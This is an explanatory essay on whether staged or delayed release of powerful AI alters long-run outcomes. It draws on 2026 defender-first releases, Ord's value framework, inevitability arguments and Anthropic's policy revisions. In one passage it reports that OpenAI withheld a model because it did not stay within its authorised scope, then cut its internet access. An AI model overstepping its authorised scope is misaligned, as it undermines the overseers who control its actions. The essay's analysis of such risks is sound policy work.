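# Does delaying or staging the release of powerful AI change the long-run outcome?

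## What staged release is and what a changed outcome would mean

Staged release means making an AI model available in steps, by user group, level of access or model size, instead of to everyone at once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all did this in 2026 with models that can find and exploit security flaws in software. People disagree about what it achieves. Some think the capability will reach everyone anyway, so holding a model back only changes when that happens. Others think the time gained can prevent irreversible harm. Still others focus on the order in which people get access, because it may decide who holds power afterwards, but they disagree about whether this is a reason for or against restricting access.

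When a developer finishes training a powerful model, it has to decide who may use it first, and rivals will probably match the model within months or years. Anthropic faced this choice in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the decision, described a model that could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. By the company's own count, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long, possibly to actors with no commitment to using them safely. It gave the model to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others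 that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and said it had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

Anthropic based its argument on what defenders would do before the ability became widely available, and did not claim that it could keep the ability to itself. The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier (the most capable models at a given time) and its wide availability.

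### The forms of staged release

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) set out six levels of access to an AI system: no access outside the developer, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface (an API), downloadable models, and public release of every component. She described staged release as release over a period fixed in advance, with time set aside between steps to monitor misuse and study harms. She estimated that serious research of this kind takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

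In 2019, OpenAI staged the release of its language model GPT-2 by size, publishing four versions over nine months. Outsiders could study weaker versions before the strongest one arrived. Releases in 2026 are mostly staged by access. The full model exists from the first day, and the stages change who may use it and on what terms.

The most common arrangement is hosted access for selected users. The model stays on the developer's servers (or a cloud provider's), and approved customers send it requests. This lets the developer monitor use, limit its volume and withdraw access from anyone who abuses it. Approved users can still give others access by sharing a login or a screen, as Solaiman pointed out. The developer does not always decide alone who gets access. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, it first gave access to about 20 partners approved by the US government, with broad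 access to follow, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that the administration had requested the restriction.

A defender-first window is a narrower idea, a period before wider release in which only selected defenders can use a model. Google opened one for Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 through its Fairwind Program for trusted cyber defenders. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported that the selected users get the model without its usual guardrails. Google planned to use their feedback to strengthen the safeguards before it widened access, but BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*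 noted that it gave no date for doing so. OpenAI followed in November with GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reported that access would start with selected customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's access tier for authorised penetration testing and exploit development, and extend to every approved customer of that tier over the following weeks. Glasswing was also a defender-first window, but it was to close with the release of a different model of similar strength. Anthropic wanted Mythos-class models in general use eventually, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

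The reasoning behind such windows predates these releases. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a guide for developers, calls the general strategy "differential access" and recommends tighter restrictions as risk rises. Developers would promote weak cyber capabilities to all defenders, manage access to middling ones, and by default deny the strongest to everyone except a few vetted defenders. The guide accepts that restrictions cannot fully keep a capability from adversaries, who may use open models slightly behind the frontier, steal an advanced model or build their own. If a developer also withholds the capability from defenders, attackers who obtain it another way will face organisations that have had no chance to prepare. Withholding a model from everyone and withholding it from everyone but defenders are therefore different policies that need separate arguments.

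The remaining form of staged release is to delay open weights. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who downloads them can run and modify the model without the developer's consent. The French company Mistral offered its trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 through an API on 6 October 2026 and put the weights up for download on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The public preview lasted the 23 days in between, and Mistral thanked its early customers and partners for their feedback. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), a study of openness in AI, proposed more stages. The developer would first publish research papers and the broad architecture, then open an API or a test page, and release the weights last, once it understood the model's safety better.

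That last step is the only one nobody can reverse. A company can quickly shut down a hosted service, but it cannot recall a file from other people's disks, and a user who has the file can strip out content filters. The step can also happen early and by accident. Solaiman recorded that Stability AI began with hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

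### Release, development and a moving frontier

Delaying a release is different from delaying development, although news reports often confuse the two. OpenAI did both in the autumn of 2026. In late September it delayed a release, holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not stay within its authorised scope as well as the company wanted. It also delayed development by pausing training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after it had cut off the models' internet access. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) dates the next public version, GPT-6.2 Astra, to nearly two months after the scrapped one.

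Delaying a release and pausing training give time to different groups. A company that withholds a finished model can still use it internally, including to build the next one, so the gap between the company and everyone else may grow. Pausing training delays the company's own progress too, though its rivals may continue. Only a training pause gives safety researchers more time before a new capability exists. Outside defenders gain very little from a withheld release unless someone lets them use the model.

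The word "spread" causes similar confusion. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first holder to other actors, by any route. The term applies most naturally to a fixed capability, such as the ability to find serious software flaws unaided, while the frontier keeps moving. In April, Anthropic expected the abilities of Mythos Preview to proliferate soon and the best models to improve substantially within a few months. It thought defending the world's software might take years.

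Suppose a rival always trails the leading developer by exactly one year. The rival gets every capability a year after the leader does, but never matches the leader's current capabilities. The claims that capabilities always spread and that the leader keeps its lead can therefore both be true. OpenAI's November launch is a small-scale example. On the day OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers, it also opened the previous model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to all Daybreak Red customers, NDTV reported. The older capability reached more customers while access to a stronger one was restricted.

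Whether the spread of a given capability or the frontier matters more depends on the worry. For software security, the spread matters more, because wide access to a model of a given strength does less damage once maintainers have repaired the flaws that such a model can find. Military or economic advantage depends on relative position, so the frontier matters more there, and the spread of last year's model may have little effect on the outcome.

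### What a delay could change

Suppose a developer has a model that can break into hospital software and withholds it for a year. If nobody uses that time to prepare, the software stays as it was, attackers get the capability a year later, and the same break-ins follow. This is a timing shift, meaning that the same events happen in the same order, only earlier or later.

Perhaps instead the hospitals use the year to repair their systems, so fewer attacks succeed and fewer patients come to harm. Thirty years later, however, the same governments, companies and laws are in place as would have been without the delay. Preventing that harm matters a great deal to the patients, and much ordinary safety policy aims at nothing more, but the delay has not changed the long-run outcome.

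The long-run outcome is the lasting state that a society reaches after the transition to powerful AI: who holds power, which rules apply, and whether an irreversible loss has occurred. A year's delay changes this outcome if it averts a catastrophe from which society could not have recovered. It could also change the outcome through path dependence, where early events permanently affect the final state, or through lock-in, by affecting which institutions or values become very hard to abandon. The change could be for the worse, since a year of exclusive access could help the wrong people gain a position from which nobody can remove them.

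### Value as an area under a curve

How much do these effects differ in size? The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, a chapter for the volume *Essays on Longtermism*, built a framework that gives at least a rough answer. Let v(t) be the value of humanity's situation at time t, measured in units of value per year. On a simple utilitarian theory this would be all the happiness of that year minus all the suffering, but other theories of value fit as well. Let 0 be the present and τ (tau) the moment when humanity's future ends. The value of the whole future, V, is the area under the curve from 0 to τ:

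V = ∫ v(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = τ.

Ord's framework works only if value can be added up and each bit of it belongs to a particular time. Ord also counts a good year in the distant future as much as a good year now, which most economists would not do. The framework does not cover parts of morality that are not about value, such as rights or unbreakable rules.

If everything moves forward by a small amount of time, δt, then science, wealth, institutions and morals all reach each level that much sooner. The curve slides to the left, and the new trajectory is v(t + δt). The change in total value is the difference between the areas under the two curves. Almost everything under the old curve is also under the new one, only earlier. The new curve lacks only the first strip of the old one, between now and δt. That strip is δt wide and roughly as high as today's value, v_0, so its area is about v_0·δt.

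What happens at the far end depends on why humanity's future ends. If the end date is fixed from outside, by the death of the sun for instance, then sliding the curve leftwards leaves room for an extra strip before that date, at the height of the final years, v_τ. Its area is about v_τ·δt. The total therefore changes by the strip gained minus the strip lost:

δV ≈ v_τ·δt − v_0·δt = (v_τ − v_0)δt.

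If the end date moves with everything else, because humanity's own technology causes the end, no extra strip appears. Only the loss remains:

δV ≈ −v_0·δt.

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord likens this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

A delay is the same operation with a negative δt. It shifts the curve to the right, fills the gap with a period at roughly today's level, and reverses both signs. If the end date is fixed, each year of delay reduces total value by about (v_τ − v_0), because a year at today's level replaces one of the final years. If the end date moves with the curve, each year of delay adds about v_0, because humanity gets another year like the present one and loses nothing later.

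Neither result contains τ, the length of the future, even though the shift lasts for ever. The long middle part of the curve has the same area in both futures, whether it covers a thousand years or a billion, so it cancels and only the strips at the edges differ. A longer future would matter here only if the curve were also higher at its end. The strips are approximations, but Ord puts the error in each below 5% for shifts of up to a year if value changes by less than 5% a year.

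This comparison uses invented numbers. A year now is worth 1, and a year at the end of humanity's future is worth 10. In the last row, the future lasts 10,000 years and is worth an average of 10 a year, for a total of 100,000.

| Change | Calculation | Effect on total value |
|---|---|---|
| One-year delay of everything, end date fixed | −(10 − 1) × 1 | −9 |
| One-year delay of everything, end date moves too | 1 × 1 | +1 |
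| Avoiding a two-year dip of 20% | 0.2 × 1 × 2 | +0.4 |
| Raising the chance of having that future by 0.1 percentage points | 0.001 × 10 × 10,000 | +100 |

A pure delay is good in one of the first two rows and bad in the other, so someone who does not know why humanity will end has to weigh the two by their probability. If p is the probability that the end date is fixed, the delay is worth −9p + (1 − p) on average, or 1 − 10p, so it is harmful in expectation when p exceeds 10%. Ord gives the same threshold for advancing progress: if final years are ten times as good as present ones, a 10% chance of a fixed end is enough to make it worthwhile. He applies the same reasoning to a permanent worldwide tyranny, where the value of faster progress depends on whether it would also make the tyranny begin sooner.

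The smoother path's +0.4 looks trivial beside the other entries, partly because the framework compares it with ten thousand years of value. It represents a fifth of everything valuable in the world for two years, and losing that much would be a disaster by any ordinary standard.

The last row is the largest because it scales with both the length of the future and its quality. It is also the least certain. On these numbers, improving the odds by about 1 in 11,000 would offset the nine units lost to a delay, and nobody can measure a release policy's effect on the fate of humanity that precisely. By the same calculation, a delay that made a lasting tyranny slightly more likely could do correspondingly great damage. The ranking also depends on a long future. If humanity had only 100 good years ahead, the same improvement of 0.1 percentage points would be worth 1 unit, much less than the 9 that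 might be lost to the delay.

Even when a delay postpones the end, an extra year at the present stage is also an extra year of exposure to that stage's dangers, such as nuclear war. The second row leaves out this risk. Ord mentions the opposite case, in which an advance skips some of the coming risk and may be worthwhile for that reason. With the invented numbers, one more year at a risk of 1 in 10,000 would mean a loss of 10 units, compared with a gain of 1 from the delay.

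### From idealised shifts to real releases

Ord analyses idealised changes rather than AI releases, and he expects real interventions to be much messier. The changes he considers are also much larger than a delayed release. He estimates that advancing all of civilisation by one year might take something comparable to a year's effort by everyone alive. When a company keeps one model from the public for six months, most of the world carries on as before, and rivals may soon supply a substitute.

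A release delay is thus more likely to be temporary, with the world later rejoining the path it would have followed anyway. Ord also has a formula for temporary effects, which replaces v_τ with the value at the moment the effect ends. Suppose a delay set everything back by a year and the world had caught up by the time a year was worth 1.5. The loss would be about (1.5 − 1) × 1, or 0.5, and would no longer depend on why humanity's future ends. The −9 and the +1 show the effect of a pure timing shift that lasts, so neither is a good estimate of the value lost or gained by withholding a model.

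Staged release also moves some developments relative to others, which a shift of the whole curve cannot represent. If defenders repair software while attackers wait, protection advances relative to attack. Ord calls this differential progress and treats it as a separate kind of intervention, one that can change where humanity is going as well as how soon it gets there. It is the most promising way for a delay of a few months to change the long-run outcome, but the relative change has to be systematic. Shifting the world's timeline by a year would also alter countless later events through the butterfly effect, but unpredictable changes give no reason to prefer one policy to another.

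An improvement is permanent only if it would not have happened later anyway, and many hopeful accounts of delay fail this further test. Ord gives the example of farming, which people invented independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever began first mostly made it happen sooner. The phonetic alphabet arose only once, and its inventors may have made more of a difference. Similarly, if a maintainer repairs a security flaw in March instead of September, the benefit lasts six months. Averting an irreversible catastrophe meets this test more easily, because nobody could have undone the loss later.

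## The case that withholding only moves the date

People who think a withheld model changes nothing lasting usually reason from the history of invention. They accept that a developer can keep a model back, and that others may then wait months or years for the capability. They deny that the wait affects where the world ends up. The full argument has four premises:

1. Once the necessary inputs exist, several groups can reach the capability.
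2. Competition rewards whoever builds and uses it.
3. No actor can bind all the others.
4. The final state depends on physics and incentives, and not on who came first.

If all four hold, one actor's restraint, such as a company holding back its model, can change only the timing of the long-run outcome.

### A stream flowing into a valley

The bluntest recent statement of this view comes from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses now. They compare civilisation to a stream that reaches the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way. If a company declines to build AI agents capable of replacing workers, they argue, somebody else will.

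They first argue that each invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before people learned to grind lenses. Once the prerequisites exist, they say, the invention soon follows, often in more than one place. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day, 14 February 1876. For AI, Barnett and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model first existed around 2020.

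Barnett and colleagues find the same convergence between whole societies. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, the two civilisations had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, the number zero, currency, a hereditary nobility and standing armies. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that this applies to social structures as well as tools.

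Societies have rejected some technologies, and the essay explains each case. Nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas did nearly the same job at nearly the same price. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them. Catholic monarchies failed to contain the printing press, Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery at home, and the United States failed to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. Barnett and colleagues accept human cloning as a real exception so far. But a country that cloned people would wait decades or centuries for any competitive advantage, and only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible.

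They concede that delay and regulation may be possible, but they think no one can permanently give up a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They think timing matters only to the people who have to wait, and they oppose delay because full automation could bring medical cures that greatly lengthen the lives of people now living.

### Simultaneous invention

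The evidence that several groups can reach the same capability (premise 1) is much older than AI. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They counted five claimants to the invention of the steamboat and at least six to that of the electric railway. They suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once the railway and the electric motor existed.

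The technology writer Kevin Kelly turned such lists into a general theory. *Progression of the Inevitable* (Kelly, 2009) argues that once the supporting technologies are in place, someone will take the next step, even if a particular inventor does not. At least 23 people made incandescent light bulbs before Edison. Kelly also compared the order in which 53 prehistoric innovations appeared in Africa, western Eurasia and East Asia, where the archaeologist John Troeng had traced them to separate origins. The correlation was 0.93 across the three regions, and 0.85 with the Americas included. Kelly calculated these figures himself, from incomplete records with loose dates.

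Patent disputes suggest how short the gap between inventors can be. Adam Jaffe, whose study Kelly cites, found that in 45% of the disputes he examined, both sides could prove they had a working model within six months of each other, and in 70% within a year. If AI followed the same pattern, withholding a model would gain very little time. But Jaffe looked at disputes over near-simultaneous inventions, so his sample left out inventors whose nearest rival was twenty years behind.

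All lists of simultaneous inventions have a version of this problem, because they leave out whatever nobody pursued. Kelly deals with part of it by noting that researchers often drop their work when they learn that someone has beaten them, so many discoveries credited to one person would otherwise have been credited to several. When the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,718 American scientists in 1974, 46% believed that others had anticipated their work once or twice, and another 16% three times or more. That is good evidence of crowding in the fields where scientists work, but it has no bearing on the fields they left alone.

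The statistics that Kelly relies on make the gap easier to see. The psychologist Dean Simonton pooled Ogburn and Thomas's list with several others, 1,546 cases in all, and counted how many had two finders, three finders and so on. The proportions fitted a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare events make when they fall at random among many chances. If discoveries have μ finders on average, the share with exactly k finders is:

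P(k) = μ^k · e^(−μ) / k!

Kelly takes the fit as a sign that discoverers are interchangeable. But the formula also gives a share for k = 0, the discoveries that nobody makes in the period. If each discovery has one finder on average, that share is e^(−1), or about 37%. With an average of three, it falls to 5%. Historians cannot count these missed discoveries, though later generations may make many of them. Whether a discoverer is replaceable therefore depends heavily on how many others are looking. Similarly, Jay Walker, who ran an invention laboratory, told Kelly that in a crowded area such as e-commerce tools, someone else had probably already had every idea his teams came up with, while a complex system in an unusual area had few rivals.

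So premise 1 is strong for abilities that several well-funded labs are pursuing, such as writing software or finding flaws in it, and weaker for anything that only one group has thought to try.

People can also have an invention and not use it. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Drago points out that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but built no carts, even though the Maya had raised, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Greek craftsmen built a mechanical astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Drago expects the reply that carts and clockwork eventually arrived everywhere, and he calls it unfalsifiable. He is right if the reply sets no deadline, since no amount of waiting could refute it.

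The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the claim more carefully in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture is that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively cease. A catastrophe that ended research or a permanent worldwide halt would break that condition. Bostrom also allowed that the conjecture could be false even if research continued, because some possible technology might be too hard to develop with any amount of effort, or humanity might never develop it while other research went on.

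Bostrom's conjecture covers basic capabilities, not particular designs, dates or owners. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he argued that even if a technology is bound to arrive, it matters when it arrives, who develops it and in what context, so someone can accept the conjecture and still reject premise 4.

### Competition and the limits of restraint

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe examines when technology pushes societies along a fixed path. He proposes that military and economic competition can do this, which would explain why societies adopt technologies they fear. Societies may try many tools and institutions, but those that choose less effective ones lose wars and markets, or copy their rivals to avoid losing. Over time the survivors come to resemble one another.

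Dafoe's account works best for many actors over long periods. A historian who looks closely at one firm or one design will find plenty of choice. The account also requires competition strong enough to hurt an actor that goes without a technology its rivals use. This may help explain why Mesoamerican cities had no carts, since they faced only other cities without them until pressure came from across the Atlantic much later. AI companies and the governments behind them watch each other closely, so premise 2 looks much more likely to hold for them.

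Rivalry affects release dates as well as adoption. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, modelled two firms whose models improve the longer they work on them. In his worked example quality after t years is 1 − e^(−γt), where γ is the speed of improvement and 1 is the best possible quality. Profits lose value at a rate r for every year of waiting. A firm with no rival releases at

t = (1/γ) · ln((γ + r)/r).

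With the illustrative values γ = 1 and r = 0.1, a developer with no rival does best to release after 2.4 years, when quality is 91% of the best possible. If there is a rival and whoever releases first takes 60% of the market, each developer gains by releasing slightly before the other. Their planned dates keep moving earlier until releasing first earns no more than following, which happens at about 0.7 years, with quality at 51%.

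Qi describes the paper as preliminary, and nobody has peer-reviewed it. The model assumes that the two firms are identical and that the first mover's market share is fixed. Even so, it illustrates why a firm might rush out a product that it would prefer to improve. It also counts against the idea that only dates are at stake. In the model a less finished product does more harm, so the race changes the amount of damage people suffer as well as its timing.

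Premise 3, that no developer can bind everyone else, also doesn't rule out joint restraint. In Qi's model, firms can keep voluntary commitments to wait if the commitments are public and each firm can detect cheating. A compulsory waiting period does badly in the same model because firms rush to submit a worse product and then stop improving it while they wait. That result depends on the improvements stopping, so it doesn't directly apply to a developer that keeps strengthening a model's safeguards while selected users have access.

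Barnett and colleagues would answer that such restraint fails wherever a technology has no good substitute. Drago replies that people can create substitutes. Governments and investors supported renewable energy for years while it could not compete with coal, and its costs fell as production grew. He wants investors to do the same for AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. The example shows that which substitutes exist depends partly on earlier decisions, but not that assistive AI can follow the same course. Drago, whose company builds AI of this kind, says he cannot guarantee it.

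He also suspects the Mechanize theory is circular, in that it infers whether a technology's advantage was large and fast enough to be decisive from whether countries built it. This is a fair complaint about the historical survey, where Barnett and colleagues judge the advantages after the event. It is weaker against their claim about AI, because they say in advance that AI will raise productivity in almost every area and that nations without it will fall behind.

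Most of Drago's other examples show at most that choices change when powerful AI arrives, which Barnett and colleagues already accept. Google published the research behind today's language models, wealthy donors funded OpenAI before it had any prospect of profit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although few of its staff expected a success. These choices probably brought powerful AI forward by years, but to refute Barnett and colleagues, Drago needs cases where choices changed the order of events or their final result. His better argument is that the order isn't fixed. He writes that nobody has to invent a bigger arrow before a bigger shield, and that defensive software need not come after offensive software.

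### What remains open once the technology exists

If the first three premises are true, many actors will eventually have the capability. Premise 4, which has the least evidence behind it, is still needed to show that the same people will hold power, that the same rules will apply, and that everyone will get through the transition without irreversible loss.

The lists of simultaneous inventions cannot show whether delay changes the long-run outcome, because they record only that a thing came to exist, not what happened to it next. Kelly recognized this in *Convergence*, a chapter of his 2010 book *What Technology Wants*, where he separates the general idea of a light bulb, which he thinks was inevitable, from any particular bulb, which depended on the inventor, the available materials and luck.

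Kelly's best example comes from the Second World War. Six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, cut off from one another by secrecy, all derived the formula for when a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. Four treated it as theory, two used it in their experiments, and one of those two built the bomb. Kelly observes that the country that put the formula to use had a very different political destiny from those that did not. The shared formula did not determine who would have nuclear weapons first, though how they then spread is a separate history.

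Barnett and colleagues' own example of the Aztecs supports the same conclusion. The Aztec capital fell two years after Cortés landed. Steel, guns and horses were only part of the reason, since smallpox and the Spaniards' local allies also played a large part. But even if the Aztecs would have developed steel themselves given another thousand years, as premise 1 implies, it would have come too late to affect who governed Mexico. The two societies may have been on the same technological path, but it mattered enormously which was further along when they met. Spain ruled Mexico for three centuries, and most Mexicans speak Spanish today.

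Sweden and Spain both had printing presses in the sixteenth century, but Sweden became Lutheran while Spain stayed Catholic. Having the press did not determine which religion a country adopted, though it is unclear whether licensing and censorship made the difference.

The best defence of premise 4 extends Dafoe's mechanism from tools to institutions. If competition eliminates inefficient governments as it does inefficient weapons, then the rules of societies will converge too, and it will not matter who set them first. Barnett and colleagues rely on something like this when they note that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had monarchs, tax officials and professional armies. They have a point at that level of description, but it is too coarse to capture differences between monarchs that mattered a good deal to their subjects. The mechanism also requires continued competition. An actor that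 gained a lasting monopoly of force would face no rivals, so its rules could survive however inefficient they were. Whether an early lead in AI could grow into such a monopoly is a question about path dependence, which evidence of simultaneous invention cannot answer.

Barnett himself has treated the social outcome as uncertain. In an earlier article that Drago quotes at length, he put the chance that human wages fall below subsistence within a hundred years at two in three, and did not rule out that people might also lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. A later Mechanize post argues that taxes and welfare would spread the gains widely. Uncertainty about the outcome does not prove that anyone can influence it, but taxes and welfare depend on political institutions, which full automation alone would not guarantee.

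### "If we do not, someone else will"

Developers usually meet the inevitability argument in this shorter form, which philosophers call the replaceability argument. It is a claim about what would happen in a world where the developer held back. To see what it requires, let H be the expected harm if a company releases a model. Let q be the probability that someone else would release a similar one if the company did not, and H′ the harm in that case. By holding back, the company avoids

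H − q·H′.

Holding back makes no difference to the expected harm when q·H′ equals H. This happens when a substitute is certain (q = 1) and exactly as harmful (H′ = H), or when it is less certain but proportionately more harmful. If a substitute is 90% likely and equally harmful, holding back still prevents a tenth of the expected harm, which could be a lot if the harm is a catastrophe. If the substitute is 90% likely and a quarter more harmful, holding back raises the expected harm by 12.5%, since 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125. "Someone else will" can therefore support either the conclusion that restraint is pointless or the incompatible conclusion that it is dangerous.

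The probability q is hard to estimate from how rivals behave during a race, because they may be racing in response to the leader. They may copy its products, learn from its publications or raise money on its success. Kelly's essay opens with a small example. Darwin kept his theory of natural selection to himself until Wallace reached the same idea. Wallace would have introduced the theory without Darwin, but his work also led Darwin to publish sooner.

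The claim that withholding only moves the date can become true simply because everyone accepts it. Suppose two laboratories must each decide whether to build a dangerous system or wait. The table gives the value of each outcome to one laboratory, in invented units.

| | The other waits | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| This laboratory waits | 4 | 0 |
| This laboratory builds | 3 | 1 |

Both laboratories would do best if both waited. Let p be the probability that one laboratory assigns to the other waiting. Its expected payoff is 4p if it waits and 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p if it builds, so waiting is better only if p is above one half. If each laboratory thinks the other will probably build, both will build, and each will feel that events proved it right. The same two laboratories would have waited if each had trusted the other enough to put p above one half.

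If building alone is worth 5 instead of 3, building is worth 1 + 4p, so whatever the other side does, it is worth more than the 4p from holding back. In this second game, changing what the sides believe about each other would not stop them from building, and only an outside penalty or an enforceable agreement would. The replaceability argument, which was self-fulfilling in the first game, is correct here regardless of what either side believes. Much of the disagreement about racing is about which of the two games the AI industry is playing.

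Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that believing AI will transform society creates competitive pressure to get there first. Drago adds that few people can advance the frontier, so a company that persuades them the result is settled can recruit them to bring it about. The Mechanize essay does end with an invitation to apply for jobs. In it, Barnett and colleagues say openly that they want to hasten what they expect. Drago goes too far when he says that people who truly thought their cause inevitable would not need to work for it, because they could consistently work to make it happen sooner.

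### Anthropic's pause pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic, a major developer, acted on reasoning of this kind. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set capability thresholds and the safeguards each would require. The company pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version included a narrow exception for an extreme emergency, and the second broadened it to let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

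Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. It describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the industry's pace, and the more careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Semafor also reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

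Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change besides competition. It said that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It added that government action had been slow and that some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, gave his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the new policy was primarily a correction of design flaws. He thought the old policy would have required Anthropic to protect its models against state-backed theft within perhaps two years, and he believed it could do so only by pausing, potentially for years, or by doing something with a similar effect.

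Karnofsky does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and he finds it implausible that the other developers would slow down if Anthropic did. He allows that one company might pause to sound the alarm if the evidence of danger and the political situation were right. But the evidence was ambiguous at the time, so he expected people to see a pause as a false alarm.

Anthropic accepts something close to the first three premises of the argument that withholding only moves the date, but not its conclusion. It worries that careless developers would do more harm if they set the pace, which is the case where H′ exceeds H. That worry makes sense only if the final state depends on who comes first. Anthropic also retained in its policy a promise to delay under certain conditions. If it has a model capable of doubling the speed of AI progress, and clear evidence that no competitor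 will soon have one, it will hold back development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Such a promise would be pointless if a delay could achieve nothing. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, and the latest version still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In April, between those revisions, it withheld Mythos Preview from general release.

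The effect on other companies may matter more than the effect on Anthropic. Williams and Freund count eleven others that have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, and Anthropic credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt theirs within months. If that is right, one firm's restraint can influence its rivals without binding them. Williams and Freund came to see the new policy as more honest than a pledge that Anthropic would probably not have kept, but they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The old policy started from strict safeguards that Anthropic could lower if rivals did not match them, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards that Anthropic raises if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

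That leaves each company waiting for evidence about the others. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show they have contained catastrophic risk, it promises to match their overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can. It expects that it will often not have enough information to know whether they can show this.

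## The case for buying time to prepare

Some people who expect dangerous AI capabilities to reach everyone eventually still want to slow their arrival. They would use the delay to repair software, stockpile protective equipment and train the people who run power grids and hospitals, all of which take time. Helen Toner makes a version of this argument in reply to a more ambitious proposal, in which governments would keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists indefinitely.

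### Keeping dangerous models from rogue actors

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose nonproliferation aimed at terrorist groups and small pariah states. They think every government has an interest in it. They deal with rivalry between the great powers separately, through a theory of deterrence in which each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance.

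Each part of the plan is based on controls over other dangerous technologies. Governments already restrict fissile material, and under the plan they would also track high-end AI chips by monitoring shipments, counting inventories and using chips that can report their own location. They would treat the weights of the most advanced models as sensitive information and protect them from theft. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for known pathogens and refuse to supply them, and AI companies would similarly detect and block malicious requests.

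Hendrycks and colleagues favour restriction because they think attackers have the advantage in the two areas that worry them most, engineered viruses and cyberattacks on infrastructure. An engineered virus copies itself while researchers are still looking for a treatment. Power grids and water systems often run software that nobody has patched for years or even decades, because the operator can't interrupt the service, the original developer has gone out of business, or other equipment works only with the old version. Defenders have to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude more generally that societies should spread a dual-use technology widely if it favours defence, and limit it if it favours attack and the damage could be catastrophic. They don't say what to do when a technology favours attack but can cause only local damage.

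### Toner's adaptation buffer

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, agrees with much of this. She thinks advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some groups would attempt them, and that society currently can't reliably prevent them. But she doesn't think lasting denial of access is the answer, mainly because the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls over time.

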